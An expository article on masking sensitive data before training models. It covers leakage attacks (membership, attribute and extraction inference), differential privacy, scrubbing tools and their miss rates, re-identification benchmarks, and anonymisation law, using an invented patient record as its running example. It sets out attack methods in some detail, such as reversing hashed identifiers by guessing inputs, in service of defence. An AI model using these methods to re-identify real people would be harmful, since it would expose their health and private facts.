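# Masking sensitive attributes in training data: effects on model leakage and on predictive performance

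## Why trained models leak and what masking is meant to stop

Masking means removing sensitive values from training data, or replacing them with something less revealing, before training a model. Practitioners also call it data obfuscation, or scrubbing when software finds and replaces sensitive spans in free text. Organisations mask data because a machine-learning model can reveal parts of its training data to people who never had access to it. The practice predates machine-learning models. Statistical agencies have long removed names from files before publishing them, and Garfinkel, Near and colleagues (2023) write in *De-Identifying Government Datasets* that experts thought this sufficient for decades. Research since the mid-1990s has shown that outsiders can often restore the names.

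Two invented records make the problem concrete. One is a clinical note:

> Ruth Okafor, 58, retired ferry pilot from Alderwick, patient no. 4471-902, seen 14 March 2024 with chest pain. HIV-positive since 2011, takes dolutegravir daily. Her brother Daniel drove her in and mentioned his own treatment for alcohol dependence.

The other is a row from the same hospital's admissions table, on which the hospital trains a model to predict readmission within 30 days:

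| Column | Value | Kind of value |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Ruth Okafor | direct identifier |
| Patient number | 4471-902 | direct identifier |
| Birth date | 2 September 1965 | quasi-identifier |
| Sex | F | quasi-identifier |
| Postcode | AW4 7QT | quasi-identifier |
| HIV status | positive | sensitive attribute |
| Medication | dolutegravir | sensitive attribute |
| Admissions in past year | 3 | ordinary feature |
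| Readmitted within 30 days | yes | label the model learns to predict |

A direct identifier singles out a person by itself, while a quasi-identifier does so only in combination with others. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that gender, birth date and postal code together re-identify between 63% and 87% of the US population. In the note, the quasi-identifiers are the age, the old job, the town and the date of the visit. A sensitive attribute is a fact that would harm someone if it came out, whether or not it identifies them. The note's sensitive attributes are the HIV diagnosis, the drug, and the alcohol treatment of Daniel, who isn't the patient.

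### How a model comes to reveal its training data

The best-understood cause of leakage is overfitting. Training adjusts a model to predict its training records well, and it usually predicts them better than fresh records. Researchers score each prediction with a loss, which is higher the further the prediction falls from the truth. The generalisation error is the average loss on fresh records minus the average loss on training records. An attacker can easily exploit this gap by feeding Ruth Okafor's row to the readmission model and, if the loss is suspiciously low, guessing that the row was in the training table. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, proved that in some cases the success of such an attack is directly proportional to the generalisation error. They also proved that a model can leak without overfitting, but their construction requires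 someone to replace the training algorithm with a malicious one, so it is less of a concern in practice.

A large enough dataset weakens this route. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that GPT-type language models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Once the training data exceed that capacity, the model has to rely on patterns that many records share. Under the scaling law they fitted, when a model trains on 100 or more tokens (word pieces) per parameter, a simple loss-based attack does no better than guessing for the average text. This offers some reassurance to the developer of a general-purpose model, but much less to a hospital that fine-tunes one on a few thousand notes.

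Memorisation can begin before overfitting does. A model can't work out from its knowledge of English or medicine that Ruth Okafor's patient number is 4471-902, so a model that reliably produces the number has stored it. Under the informal test in Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), a learning algorithm has memorised an example's label if the trained model predicts that label and a model trained without the example probably would not. Feldman theorises that good accuracy can require memorisation because real datasets have a long tail of rare and atypical cases, with too few examples of each. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes a related theorem, that a model must memorise one-of-a-kind records to learn optimally, but notes that the proof assumes extreme data in which such records play a central role. Storing a patient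 number doesn't help a model make predictions about future patients, so deleting it should have little effect on accuracy, though deleting an unusual diagnosis might reduce accuracy somewhat.

In *Memory Dial* (2026), a framework for training language models under adjustable pressure to memorise, models memorised frequent sequences better than rare ones at every setting. Rare sequences gained the most as the pressure rose but never caught up. Rare values are still a problem because a model can get them right only by storing them.

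Leakage also depends heavily on what the model is trained to predict. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI fine-tuned models to rewrite emails, some of which contained invented four-digit codes. When the input draft showed the code, the models learned to copy it, and their recall without the draft stayed extremely weak even after heavy repetition. When the code was redacted from the input but left in the target rewrite, the models memorized it, sometimes after very few repetitions. A team that masks the inputs of its training pairs but not the targets therefore recreates the condition in which the models memorized the codes.

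Some leakage does not depend on any particular record. Dolutegravir is an HIV drug, so a model trained on thousands of rows can link it with HIV, and it would do so even if Ruth Okafor's record were not among them. If the HIV column is deleted, the medication column still reveals the diagnosis. This makes medication a proxy, an unmasked feature from which someone can predict a masked one. Jegorova, Kaul and colleagues (2021), in *Survey*, describe models that learn attributes their task does not require, and conclude that data obfuscation does not reliably prevent this.

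### What each attacker has and wins

Privacy researchers define an attack as a game, a practice borrowed from cryptography. A challenger draws a dataset and trains a model, and the attacker makes a guess using a stated amount of knowledge and access. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) puts the main attacks on training data into this form. Black-box access lets the attacker send inputs and read outputs, as a customer of an online service does, while white-box access gives the attacker the model file. Some black-box services return a probability for every possible answer and others return only the top answer. An operator can also cap the number of queries.

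| Attack | What the attacker has | What counts as a win | In the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-identification | the masked data and an outside source, but no model | the person behind a record | matching "58, retired ferry pilot, Alderwick" to Ruth Okafor |
| Extraction | access to the model | any personal value from the training data | getting the model to output "4471-902" |
| Reconstruction | access to the model and the masked record | the value behind the mask | restoring the name at the start of the note |
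| Membership inference | access to the model and a full record | whether the record was in the training data | learning that the row was in the hospital's table |
| Attribute inference | access to the model and part of a person's record | that person's sensitive attribute | inferring HIV status from the other columns |

Reconstruction is much easier when the attacker also has a list of candidates, such as the names of everyone in Alderwick. Lukas and colleagues call this version personally identifiable information (PII) inference. Their attack inserts each candidate into the gap and keeps the one that makes the whole passage most probable under the model.

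Knowing that someone's record was in the training data can reveal sensitive information about them, depending on where the data came from. If it came from an HIV clinic, for example, being in the data implies an HIV diagnosis.

Researchers disagree about whether attribute inference is a privacy violation. *Provable Membership Inference Privacy* (2022) reports an argument that it should not count as one, because inferring attributes is the entire goal of statistical learning. Yeom and colleagues address this by counting only how much better the attack works on people in the training data than on the general population. Another yardstick is the imputation baseline, which is how well an attacker could guess the attribute from population data without the model. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, found that several published black-box attacks did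 not beat it. Ruth Okafor may not care about the distinction, since an insurer who infers her HIV status harms her either way. But it affects the remedy, because removing her row from the table does not protect her if the inference rests on a general link between drug and diagnosis.

A defence against one of these attacks may not protect against another. Salem and colleagues compared their games in pairs and, wherever protection did not transfer, built an example that was secure against one attack and completely insecure against the other.

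### How to score an attack, and a model

In Yeom and colleagues' membership inference experiment, a fair coin flip decides whether the attacker sees a record from the training data or a fresh one. The attacker's advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so it is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. An attack that flags 60% of members and 20% of non-members has an advantage of 0.4.

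Most attacks produce a score rather than a yes or no. Evaluations usually summarize these scores with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a random member of the training data scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Because the AUC is an average, it can stay close to 0.5 even when an attack identifies a few unusual records with near certainty but is useless on the rest. Careful evaluations therefore also report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate.

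Measures of attribute inference need to correct for easy guesses. If 95% of patients are HIV-negative, always guessing "negative" is right 95% of the time. Salem and colleagues therefore rescale advantage as (success − baseline) / (1 − baseline), so an attack that is right 96% of the time has an advantage of only 0.2.

For extraction, recall is the share of the personal values in the training data that the attacker recovers, and precision is the share of the attacker's guesses that are real. When a planted secret never quite comes out, exposure can still detect it. The auditor ranks every possible secret by its probability under the model and computes

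$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of candidates}) - \log_2(\text{rank of the true secret}).$$

With 10,000 four-digit codes the maximum is about 13.3, when the true code ranks first.

Utility is how well the model does its intended job on unseen data. For the readmission model that could be plain accuracy. For language models it is usually perplexity:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \Pr(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

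Here $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the tokens of a test text. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 14 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely ones.

### Where the defences act

Masking changes the data and leaves the training algorithm as it was, so an organisation can mask its records and then hand them to an outside company for training. *Anonymizing Machine Learning Models* (Goldsteen, Ezov and colleagues, 2020) emphasises this advantage over differentially private methods, which require control over the learning process.

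DP-SGD, the standard differentially private way to train a neural network, modifies the optimiser. Ordinary training computes a gradient from each record, which is the direction in which that record would move the model's parameters. DP-SGD clips each gradient to a maximum length, which limits how far any one record can move the parameters, and then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients. Ruth Okafor's name is still in the data, but her note has only a bounded effect on the trained model.

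Output filters restrict what a model returns. The operator might blank out anything that looks like a patient number, return only the top label, or refuse further queries after a set number. The stored value remains in the model, so an attacker with the model file can bypass the filter.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a property of a procedure, here the training algorithm, rather than of a dataset. Call two datasets $D$ and $D'$ adjacent if they differ in one record. A randomised training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every adjacent pair and every set $O$ of possible resulting models,

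$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta.$$

Differential privacy requires any given outcome of training to be nearly as likely without Ruth Okafor's record as with it. Epsilon sets how close the two probabilities must be. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ her record can make an outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely, at $\varepsilon = 1$ about 2.7 times, and at $\varepsilon = 8$ about 3,000 times. Delta is a small amount of probability by which an outcome may exceed that limit. Lukas and colleagues set it to one divided by the number of training records. With $\delta = 0$ the guarantee is called "pure" differential privacy.

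*An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) restates the definition as a limit on an attacker who must decide whether a record was in the data. If $P_{FA}$ is the rate of false alarms and $P_{MD}$ the rate of missed members, then

$$P_{FA} + e^{\varepsilon}P_{MD} \ge 1-\delta \quad\text{and}\quad e^{\varepsilon}P_{FA} + P_{MD} \ge 1-\delta.$$

When $\delta = 0$, an attacker who accepts 5% false alarms can catch at most 13.6% of members at $\varepsilon = 1$, but at $\varepsilon = 8$ the inequalities permit catching more than 99.9%. So the proof excludes almost nothing at $\varepsilon = 8$, a value that real deployments have used. Models trained at $\varepsilon = 8$ tend to resist actual attacks far better than the proof guarantees, but that is an experimental finding and depends on the attacks people have tried.

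*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, treats differential privacy as a way to quantify the risk to individuals when their information appears in a dataset.

### By whom and about whom

Lukas and colleagues distinguish between a model revealing who contributed its training data and revealing whom the data are about. Differential privacy addresses the first by limiting what anyone can learn from the inclusion of a particular record, or a particular contributor's records, in training. The model can still learn a fact in those records if it also appears in other people's records.

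In a table with one row per patient, protecting the people who contributed data is nearly the same as protecting the people it describes, because each row is about the person who supplied it. Text, however, often describes people who didn't write it. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, give the example of Alice, who tells Bob in a message that she is getting divorced. Deleting everything Alice wrote would leave the divorce in the data, because Bob has asked her about custody and told Charlie the news. The paper also includes a real email in which an employee of the energy company Enron sent his wife's social security number to a colleague. She had contributed nothing, so a guarantee to contributors would not cover her. Nor would it cover Daniel Okafor, whose alcohol treatment is mentioned in his sister's note.

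Repetition makes this worse because the guarantee weakens from $\varepsilon$ for one record to $k\varepsilon$ for a group of $k$ records. Suppose Ruth Okafor's HIV status appears in twelve notes and the hospital trains with $\varepsilon = 1$ per note. The permitted ratio for the twelve notes together is $e^{12}$, or about 163,000. The hospital can fix this case by counting all of a patient's notes as one record, but Ruth's status may also appear in Daniel's notes.

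Masking targets information about particular people, whoever wrote it. A scrubber that recognises "Ruth Okafor" removes the name from every note it appears in, and it can remove Daniel's name too. But somebody has to specify in advance what counts as sensitive, and the software finds it imperfectly. Brown and colleagues think that this is realistic only for well-defined items whose meaning doesn't depend on context, such as a phone number written as consecutive digits. No list of patterns will contain a description like "retired ferry pilot from Alderwick". The model also still trains on the rest of the note unchanged, so it may fit that note better than one it hasn't seen, which is enough for membership inference.

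Scrubbing and differentially private training therefore can't replace each other. In models fine-tuned on European court cases, Lukas and colleagues found that scrubbing alone cut extraction of personal information to about zero, but membership inference still had an AUC of 0.82. Differentially private training alone reduced membership inference to chance but still leaked about 3% of the personal information. The near-zero extraction figure makes scrubbing look somewhat better than it is, because they used the same software to remove the names and to count the ones that leaked.

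## Finding what to mask and measuring what is missed

A hospital has to measure how many names its scrubbing software missed, because the software does not record them. The hospital first lists the columns and entity types that could hold personal information and sorts them into direct identifiers, quasi-identifiers and sensitive attributes. It then runs detectors over the data and has people check a sample of the output. Finally, someone tries to identify people in the masked data, using the methods an outsider would.

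### Making the list

Most of the columns to mask in a table can be identified from their headings, but headings can be misleading. A column called "reason for visit" may contain whatever a receptionist typed, including a daughter's name and phone number, so it needs the same treatment as a clinical note. An internal patient code that stays the same from visit to visit links all of one person's records in the table, even if the code itself looks meaningless.

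To check the quasi-identifiers, the hospital groups the rows by birth date, sex and postcode and counts the rows in each group. Ruth Okafor's row is probably alone in its group, so anyone who knows those three facts about her can find it. Coarser values make the groups bigger. When every group has at least k rows, the table is k-anonymous, and the UK standard for health data uses k = 5. This protection covers only the columns used to form the groups. An acquaintance who also knows that Ruth Okafor was in hospital three times last year can search on that, which may narrow her group of five to one row.

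For text, the list consists of entity types such as names, places, dates, record numbers, employers, occupations and family relationships. Each type needs a written definition because people disagree about borderline cases, such as whether "2011" is a date or whether "her brother" counts as personal information about Daniel. In *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026), annotators wrote down what court judgments revealed about each person in them, and their answers matched in 91.3% of comparisons. If people agree only about nine times in ten on what a text reveals, a detector's score of 99% on a loosely defined type doesn't mean much.

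### How detectors work and where they fail

A pattern rule describes the shape of a value. For the hospital's patient numbers the rule might be "four digits, a hyphen, three digits", which finds 4471-902 wherever it occurs. Such rules are fast, and anyone can read them to see what they cover. But this rule misses "4471 902" and "4471902", and it matches any spare-part number with the same shape. Oh and colleagues give the similar example of phone numbers, which people write as both (555) 123-4567 and 5551234567. Developers can add a rule for each variant they think of, and for some identifiers they can also test the digits. A credit card number, for instance, ends in a check digit calculated from the others, and most random strings fail this check.

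Names follow no fixed pattern, so software finds them with named-entity recognition (NER). Developers train a model on text in which people have labelled the names, places and organisations. The model splits new text into tokens and gives each one a probability for every label, such as "start of a person's name", "continuation of a person's name" or "none". In "Her brother Daniel drove her in", the surrounding words make it very likely that "Daniel" is a name, even if that word never occurred in the labelled text. The software joins neighbouring tokens with matching labels into a span and masks it.

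NER is less accurate on text that differs from the model's training data. The model can miss names because of clinical shorthand, misspellings or missing capitals, or because a surname is unfamiliar or a first name is also an ordinary word, such as Grace or Will. It may also mistake "Parkinson" in "Parkinson's disease" for a patient's name and mask the diagnosis. Lowering the probability threshold for masking a token catches more names but also masks more words that aren't names.

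Pattern rules also produce false positives. One tablet for high blood pressure contains 5 mg of amlodipine and 10 mg of benazepril, which a doctor may write as "5/10". A date rule will match both this and "pain 7/10" as a day and a month. The model then trains on notes in which some doses have been masked as dates. How much this harms its predictions depends on the task, but the hospital should at least know how often it happens. The usual measure is precision, the share of masked spans that really were sensitive. Recall alone can be misleading, because a tool that masks the whole note has perfect recall.

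Many tools, including Microsoft's Presidio, combine pattern rules with named-entity recognition (NER). A newer approach is to prompt a general-purpose language model to remove identifying information from the text, but this takes more computing time.

### Counting the misses

A detector's recall is the share of the sensitive values in the data that it finds. A recall of 97% sounds good, but on one million names it leaves 30,000 in the data. A single figure for all types together can hide much worse results, as in this invented example:

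| Entity type | Occurrences | Recall | Left in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 6,000,000 | 99.5% | 30,000 |
| Names | 1,000,000 | 97% | 30,000 |
| Patient numbers | 900,000 | 99.9% | 900 |
| Occupations | 100,000 | 40% | 60,000 |
| All types | 8,000,000 | 98.5% | 120,900 |

The detector misses most of the occupations, yet overall recall is 98.5% because dates are so common and easy to find. A hospital should therefore report recall separately for each type of information, and also by kind of document and language if its records vary.

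Recall per mention also understates how many people are exposed. Suppose Ruth Okafor's name occurs in twelve notes and the detector has a 97% chance of catching each mention. If the misses are independent, it catches all twelve only 69% of the time. Real misses tend to cluster, because a detector that fails on an unusual surname once will probably fail on it again. Some patients' names are therefore masked throughout, while others are exposed in every note. Oh and colleagues therefore also report a stricter measure, entity recall, which counts a name as masked only if the tool masked every mention of it.

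To estimate any of these figures, reviewers have to read original notes and mark the sensitive values themselves. They should do this before seeing the detector's output, because otherwise they may check the highlighted spans and skim the rest. If they find 1,000 names and the detector missed 30 of them, the estimated recall is 97%, but sampling error alone makes anything from about 96% to 98% plausible. Across a million names, that range means 20,000 to 40,000 left unmasked. Even if the detector misses none of 300 patient numbers, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1%.

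### What is left when the detector misses nothing

Suppose the detector finds every name, place, record number and full date in Ruth Okafor's note:

> [NAME], 58, retired ferry pilot from [PLACE], patient no. [NUMBER], seen [DATE] with chest pain. HIV-positive since 2011, takes dolutegravir daily. Her brother [NAME] drove her in and mentioned his own treatment for alcohol dependence.

Recall on the listed types is 100%, but a former colleague would still recognise the woman in the note, because there can't be many 58-year-old women who used to be ferry pilots. The colleague would then learn of her HIV diagnosis and, knowing that she has a brother, of his alcohol treatment. Adding occupations to the list would fix this note, but the next one may mention a lottery win or a rare accident. The only way to find out how much such clues reveal is to try to identify people from the masked text.

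### Attacking masked text with a language model

*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is a test of this kind, applied to 12 anonymisation tools. Each test profile combines five attributes from real US census records, such as date of birth, state, occupation and marital status, with one invented direct identifier, such as a phone number or an address. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, then wrote a text around each profile in the form of a medical appointment, a chatbot conversation or a meeting. The easy version gives the facts in standard form, the hard version disguises them with slang, odd formatting or partial masking, and a third version only implies the five census attributes.

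After a tool has masked the text, GPT-4.1 acts as the attacker and tries to infer each attribute. If it recovers the direct identifier, the person counts as re-identified. Otherwise, the researchers calculate the probability that a match on the correctly guessed attributes would pick out the right person from the whole US population. If that probability is above 20%, the person also counts as re-identified. Unlike recall, this measure weights attributes by how much they help identify someone, so a tool is penalized far more for missing an exact birth date than for missing a person's sex.

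The table gives the percentage of people re-identified, for some of the tools.

| Tool | Standard form | Disguised | Only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 100 | 98 | 32 |
| Azure (NER and rules) | 22 | 33 | 21 |
| Presidio (NER and rules) | 41 | 77 | 30 |
| Scrubadub (NER and rules) | 37 | 89 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 with a prompt from Anthropic | 26 | 58 | 19 |
| Average of all 12 tools | 44 | 69 | 28 |

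When the text stated facts in standard form, the tools removed most direct identifiers, and the remaining risk came mainly from combinations of other attributes. Many of the NER tools failed on disguised direct identifiers. Language models did better, although the re-identification rate for GPT-4.1 still more than doubled. Masking had almost no effect when the text only implied the facts. Azure, Microsoft's commercial service, had the lowest re-identification rates on explicit facts, partly because it often removed harmless words too.

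Misses also add up within a text. With one direct identifier per text, the worst tool tested let the attacker recover it in 33% of cases, and with five per text the attacker re-identified 94% of people. On a set of 50 profiles, Presidio's rate rose from 48% in English to 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese, while Azure and GPT-4.1 did about as well in all three languages.

These rates don't transfer directly to an average patient. Krčo and colleagues chose only profiles whose five attributes would identify the person with more than 90% probability, so the test describes people who are easy to identify. With only 100 profiles, gaps of a few points between tools are unreliable. However, GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and attackers now have much stronger models. The researchers also tried later GPT models as attackers, but GPT-5, for one, often refused to guess. A hospital that runs its own test should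 check for refusals, because they look like successful masking in the results.

*RAT-Bench* also shows how much the results depend on the list of attributes to mask. In one method it covers, a language model attacks the text, another call to the model rewrites whatever gave the person away, and the cycle repeats. When the researchers gave this method the exact 15 attributes they would score it on, re-identification from standard-form text fell to 2%. The rate was 44% with a random five of those attributes and 56% with Presidio's default list, which was worse than the result for Presidio itself. A hospital can't know in advance which facts an attacker will use, so it should expect results closer to the last two figures.

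### People whom the masking overlooks

Krčo and colleagues follow one person per text. Oh and colleagues tested what masked text reveals about everyone in it. Their benchmark, SPIA, has 144 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and 531 short synthetic online texts, which together mention 1,712 people. For each person the annotators recorded whatever the text revealed in 15 categories, from passport number and email address to age, occupation and nationality. After masking, a language model first lists the people it can still distinguish and then infers the same 15 kinds of fact about each of them. The main score is the share of facts that it fails to recover:

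$$\text{protection} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i A_i}{\sum_i O_i}$$

Here $O_i$ is the number of facts that the original text revealed about person $i$, and $A_i$ is the number that the attacker still gets right. A partly right answer, such as California for Los Angeles, counts as half.

An NER model built for such court judgments masked every mention of 99.7% of the direct identifiers and 92.3% of the quasi-identifiers. These rates are excellent by the usual measures, but the protection score was only 33%, meaning the attacker still recovered two-thirds of the facts. The best score on the judgments was 68%, from a method that paraphrases the whole text, which made the judgments much less readable and lost much of their meaning. The best method reached 87% on the online texts, which give the attacker less context because they average 260 characters, compared with 3,900 for the judgments.

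The protection score of 33% means that masking nearly all the identifiers left most of the other personal facts in place, where anyone who works out who a person is can read them. It does not mean that an outsider could name two-thirds of the people. The score gives a correctly inferred sex the same weight as a recovered passport number, and it doesn't subtract what an attacker could have guessed without the text. A judgment that still makes sense will usually show that one person is a judge and another a defendant. The judgments are also public, so the attacking model may have seen some of them in training.

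SPIA is also relevant to Daniel Okafor's position. One of the methods tested rewrites a text to protect one chosen person, who was the applicant in the court judgments. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the rewriter, the method protected 47% of the facts about applicants but only 36% of the facts about everyone in the documents. A hospital that sets up its scrubber to protect "the patient" can expect a similar gap for relatives, and its hand-checkers should count misses about relatives separately.

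### When masked data count as anonymous

Privacy law generally does not apply to data that are truly anonymous, so organisations have a strong incentive to describe their masked data that way. The US health privacy law, HIPAA, offers them a checklist. Its "Safe Harbor" method requires a hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including:

- names
- places smaller than a state, apart from the first three digits of some postal codes
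- all parts of a date except the year, and ages over 89
- phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses
- social security, medical record and account numbers
- fingerprints and full-face photographs

The last item on the list is any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. The list covers relatives as well as the patient, so an American hospital would remove Daniel's name as well as his sister's. Ruth Okafor's age, her diagnosis and the year 2011 could stay. Her old job isn't on the list unless someone decides it is a unique characteristic. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify her. Instead of using the list, the hospital can have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small.

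European law has no such list and instead depends on whether people can be identified from the data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, set out its current reading of this test in *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted in July 2026. Data are personal if someone could distinguish an individual from others by means they are reasonably likely to use, even without learning a name. In the draft's example, many people on a street wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. The details in "Retired ferry pilot, 58" can single someone out in the same way. For data to count as anonymous, the chance of identification doesn't have to be zero, but it must be insignificant in practice.

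The draft turns this into three criteria, which the law firm William Fry summarises. No record should be unique in the dataset, no record should be linkable with high likelihood to the same person's record elsewhere, and nobody should be able to draw a specific and meaningful inference. Data are safely anonymous if they meet all three criteria and need further analysis if they don't. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026, so the details may change.

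Under the draft's rules, a dataset is anonymous as a whole only if the chance of identification is insignificant for every person in it. At 97% recall, the 30,000 leftover names would make the entire dataset personal data unless the hospital could separate them out. The classification also depends on who holds the data. The same file can be personal data for the hospital, which has the original records, and anonymous for an independent research institute, which does not. But a contractor that trains a model on the hospital's behalf has to treat the data as the hospital would, so sending masked records to that contractor doesn't exempt them from the law.

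The EDPB adopted a second draft on the same day, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), for companies that collect training data from the internet. It lists pattern-based filtering, anonymisation and pseudonymisation among the steps a company could take after collection to keep only the information it needs. It treats these as ways to reduce risk, and a company that has run a filter can't assume its data are anonymous. Pseudonymised data remain personal data under EU law.

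In its *Provvedimento del 23 settembre 2026* (2026), the Italian data protection authority, Garante Privacy, applied the European test to a medical database. The EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* summarises the case. IQVIA Solutions Italy held records on about one million patients of 800 family doctors and maintained that the records were anonymous. The authority found that each patient had a persistent code, which allowed the patient to be followed over time. Together with the year of birth, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions and location data, the code made it possible to single patients out and potentially re-identify them. A training table with the same columns would have the same problem, although the order was not about training a model.

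The database also held names, tax codes or other direct identifiers for about 3,370 patients, roughly one in 300. Hennis (2026), in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?*, traces the failure to free-text fields where doctors had typed identifying details. The extraction software didn't remove these details, and IQVIA hadn't checked what the software extracted. Reading a modest random sample of those fields would very probably have revealed the problem.

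Two risk assessments commissioned by IQVIA rated the risk of re-identification as low. Hennis reports that the authority found the k-anonymity analysis insufficient because it covered only some of the attributes. The same weakness leaves Ruth Okafor exposed through her three admissions. IQVIA also pointed out that its patient codes were meaningless strings. The authority answered that hashing an identifier into such a string makes it unreadable but leaves the record just as unique. IQVIA has reserved the right to appeal, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026).

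## Choosing what to put in place of a sensitive value

The hospital can replace a sensitive value in several ways, which differ in how much of the original they keep and in whether Ruth Okafor gets the same replacement every time she appears. The second difference largely determines how easily an outsider can collect everything the data contain about her. Most projects need several methods, because patient numbers, birth dates and clinical narratives call for different treatment.

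### Deletion and placeholders

The hospital can drop the name column from the admissions table, since a name adds little to a prediction of readmission. Dropping the HIV column is a harder decision, because the model loses a feature that may matter while the medication column still reveals the diagnosis. Deleting the sensitive values from the note leaves "58, retired ferry pilot from, patient no., seen with chest pain". If the hospital deleted every copy, no key or lookup table can restore those values, but anyone who recognises the ferry pilot can still fill in the name.

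A single placeholder keeps the shape of the sentence:

> [MASK], 58, retired ferry pilot from [MASK], patient no. [MASK], seen [MASK] with chest pain.

The words around an untyped mask usually reveal what type of value it replaced. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (Deußer, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes RedactBuster, a model that predicts the type of a redacted value from its sentence with high accuracy. The hospital therefore gives up little privacy by using typed placeholders such as [NAME] or [PLACE], and the model it trains can at least learn that a person came from a place on a date. Numbering the placeholders within each note, as [NAME_1] and [NAME_2], also keeps Ruth and Daniel distinct.

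The main weakness of any placeholder is that it makes the values the detector missed obvious. If a note contains eleven [NAME] tokens and one "Okafor", the reader knows whose note it is.

### Why a pseudonym needs a secret key

A pseudonym is a substitute that stays the same each time the same value occurs. The hospital could give each patient a random number and keep a list of who has which number, but then every department that masks data would need the list. Computing the pseudonym from the value itself is more convenient. The obvious tool is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a random-looking string that is always the same for that input.

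An attacker can't reverse a good hash function but can guess the input. A ten-digit phone number has at most ten billion possible values, so the attacker can hash each one until the output matches the string in the data. *Contact Discovery in Mobile Messengers* reports trying every mobile number in the world in under 150 seconds with password-cracking software. Ruth Okafor's patient number has seven digits, so finding it would take far less time.

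Hashed names are no safer. Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2018), in *Options for encoding names for data linking*, advised the Australian Bureau of Statistics on how to encode names from the census. In a seminar there, they recovered a volunteer's name from its SHA-256 hash in a few seconds by hashing a directory of Australian names. Australians have fewer than 400,000 distinct surnames, but a hash resists this attack only if there are at least $2^{128}$ equally likely inputs.

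Companies have nevertheless treated hashed data as anonymous. In 2024 staff at the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, warned against this, citing the agency's case against BetterHelp, an online counselling service. According to the complaint, BetterHelp sent Facebook its users' hashed email addresses, knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing. A company with a large list of email addresses can do this simply by hashing its own list and looking for matches.

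An HMAC (hash-based message authentication code) prevents such guessing by mixing a secret key into the hash. Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026), in *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs*, used one to mask computer-security records before fine-tuning small language models. Their code for a value is

$$\text{code} = \text{first 8 hexadecimal digits of } \mathrm{HMAC}_K(\text{type} \,\|\, \text{value}),$$

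where $\|$ joins two strings and $K$ is the key. The HMAC itself applies the hash function $H$ twice:

$$\mathrm{HMAC}_K(m) = H\big((K \oplus o) \,\|\, H((K \oplus i) \,\|\, m)\big).$$

Here $o$ and $i$ are fixed public constants, and $\oplus$ is the bitwise XOR that combines each with the key. The name Ruth Okafor might become [NAME_7c1e09ab] wherever it appears. Because the calculation includes the type, a patient called Lincoln and the city of Lincoln get different codes. An attacker without $K$ can't calculate the code for a guessed name, so the phone-number attack fails.

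The length of the code matters too. *AnonShield*, a tool described by Kapelinski, Lautert and colleagues (2026), in *AnonShield*, lets the operator keep anything from 0 to 64 digits. At 0 the result is just a typed placeholder. If the code is too short, two patients may get the same one, and the data will merge their histories. With $n$ distinct values and $N$ possible codes, the chance of at least one such collision is about

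$$1 - e^{-n^2/(2N)}.$$

Eight hexadecimal digits give about 4.3 billion codes. The chance that at least two patients share a code is about 1% for 10,000 patients but 69% for 100,000. With ten digits, it is 0.5% for 100,000 patients and 37% for a million, so a large hospital should use more than ten. *AnonLFI 2.0* (2025) lists the missing key and the short codes among the faults of the first version of a tool built for Brazilian incident-response teams.

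The hospital also has to standardize the values before computing codes. Only identical inputs get the same code from a hash, so "Ruth Okafor", "R. Okafor" and "Okafor, Ruth" get three unrelated codes. Some tools for text therefore first identify which expressions refer to the same person. Deußer and colleagues mention one such tool, PSILENCE, for arbitration documents.

### What the key holder and outsiders can undo

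Anyone with the key can reverse an HMAC of a name or phone number as easily as a plain hash, by computing the code for every candidate. Culnane and colleagues argue that no better function can prevent this. If a hospital can check whether a new patient called Ruth Okafor matches an existing code, it can run the same check on every name in the phone book. The argument also applies to encryption and to random numbers stored in a lookup table. The only way they see to prevent reversal is to give several names the same code, which deliberately loses information and makes the matching less accurate.

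*AnonShield* keeps a database of its replacements so that an administrator can re-identify records. Kapelinski and colleagues say this requires both the database and the key. But the database stores each original value next to its code, so a thief would not need the key unless the operator had encrypted the database. A hospital that will never need to trace a record back can avoid this problem by keeping no database and destroying the key after masking the data.

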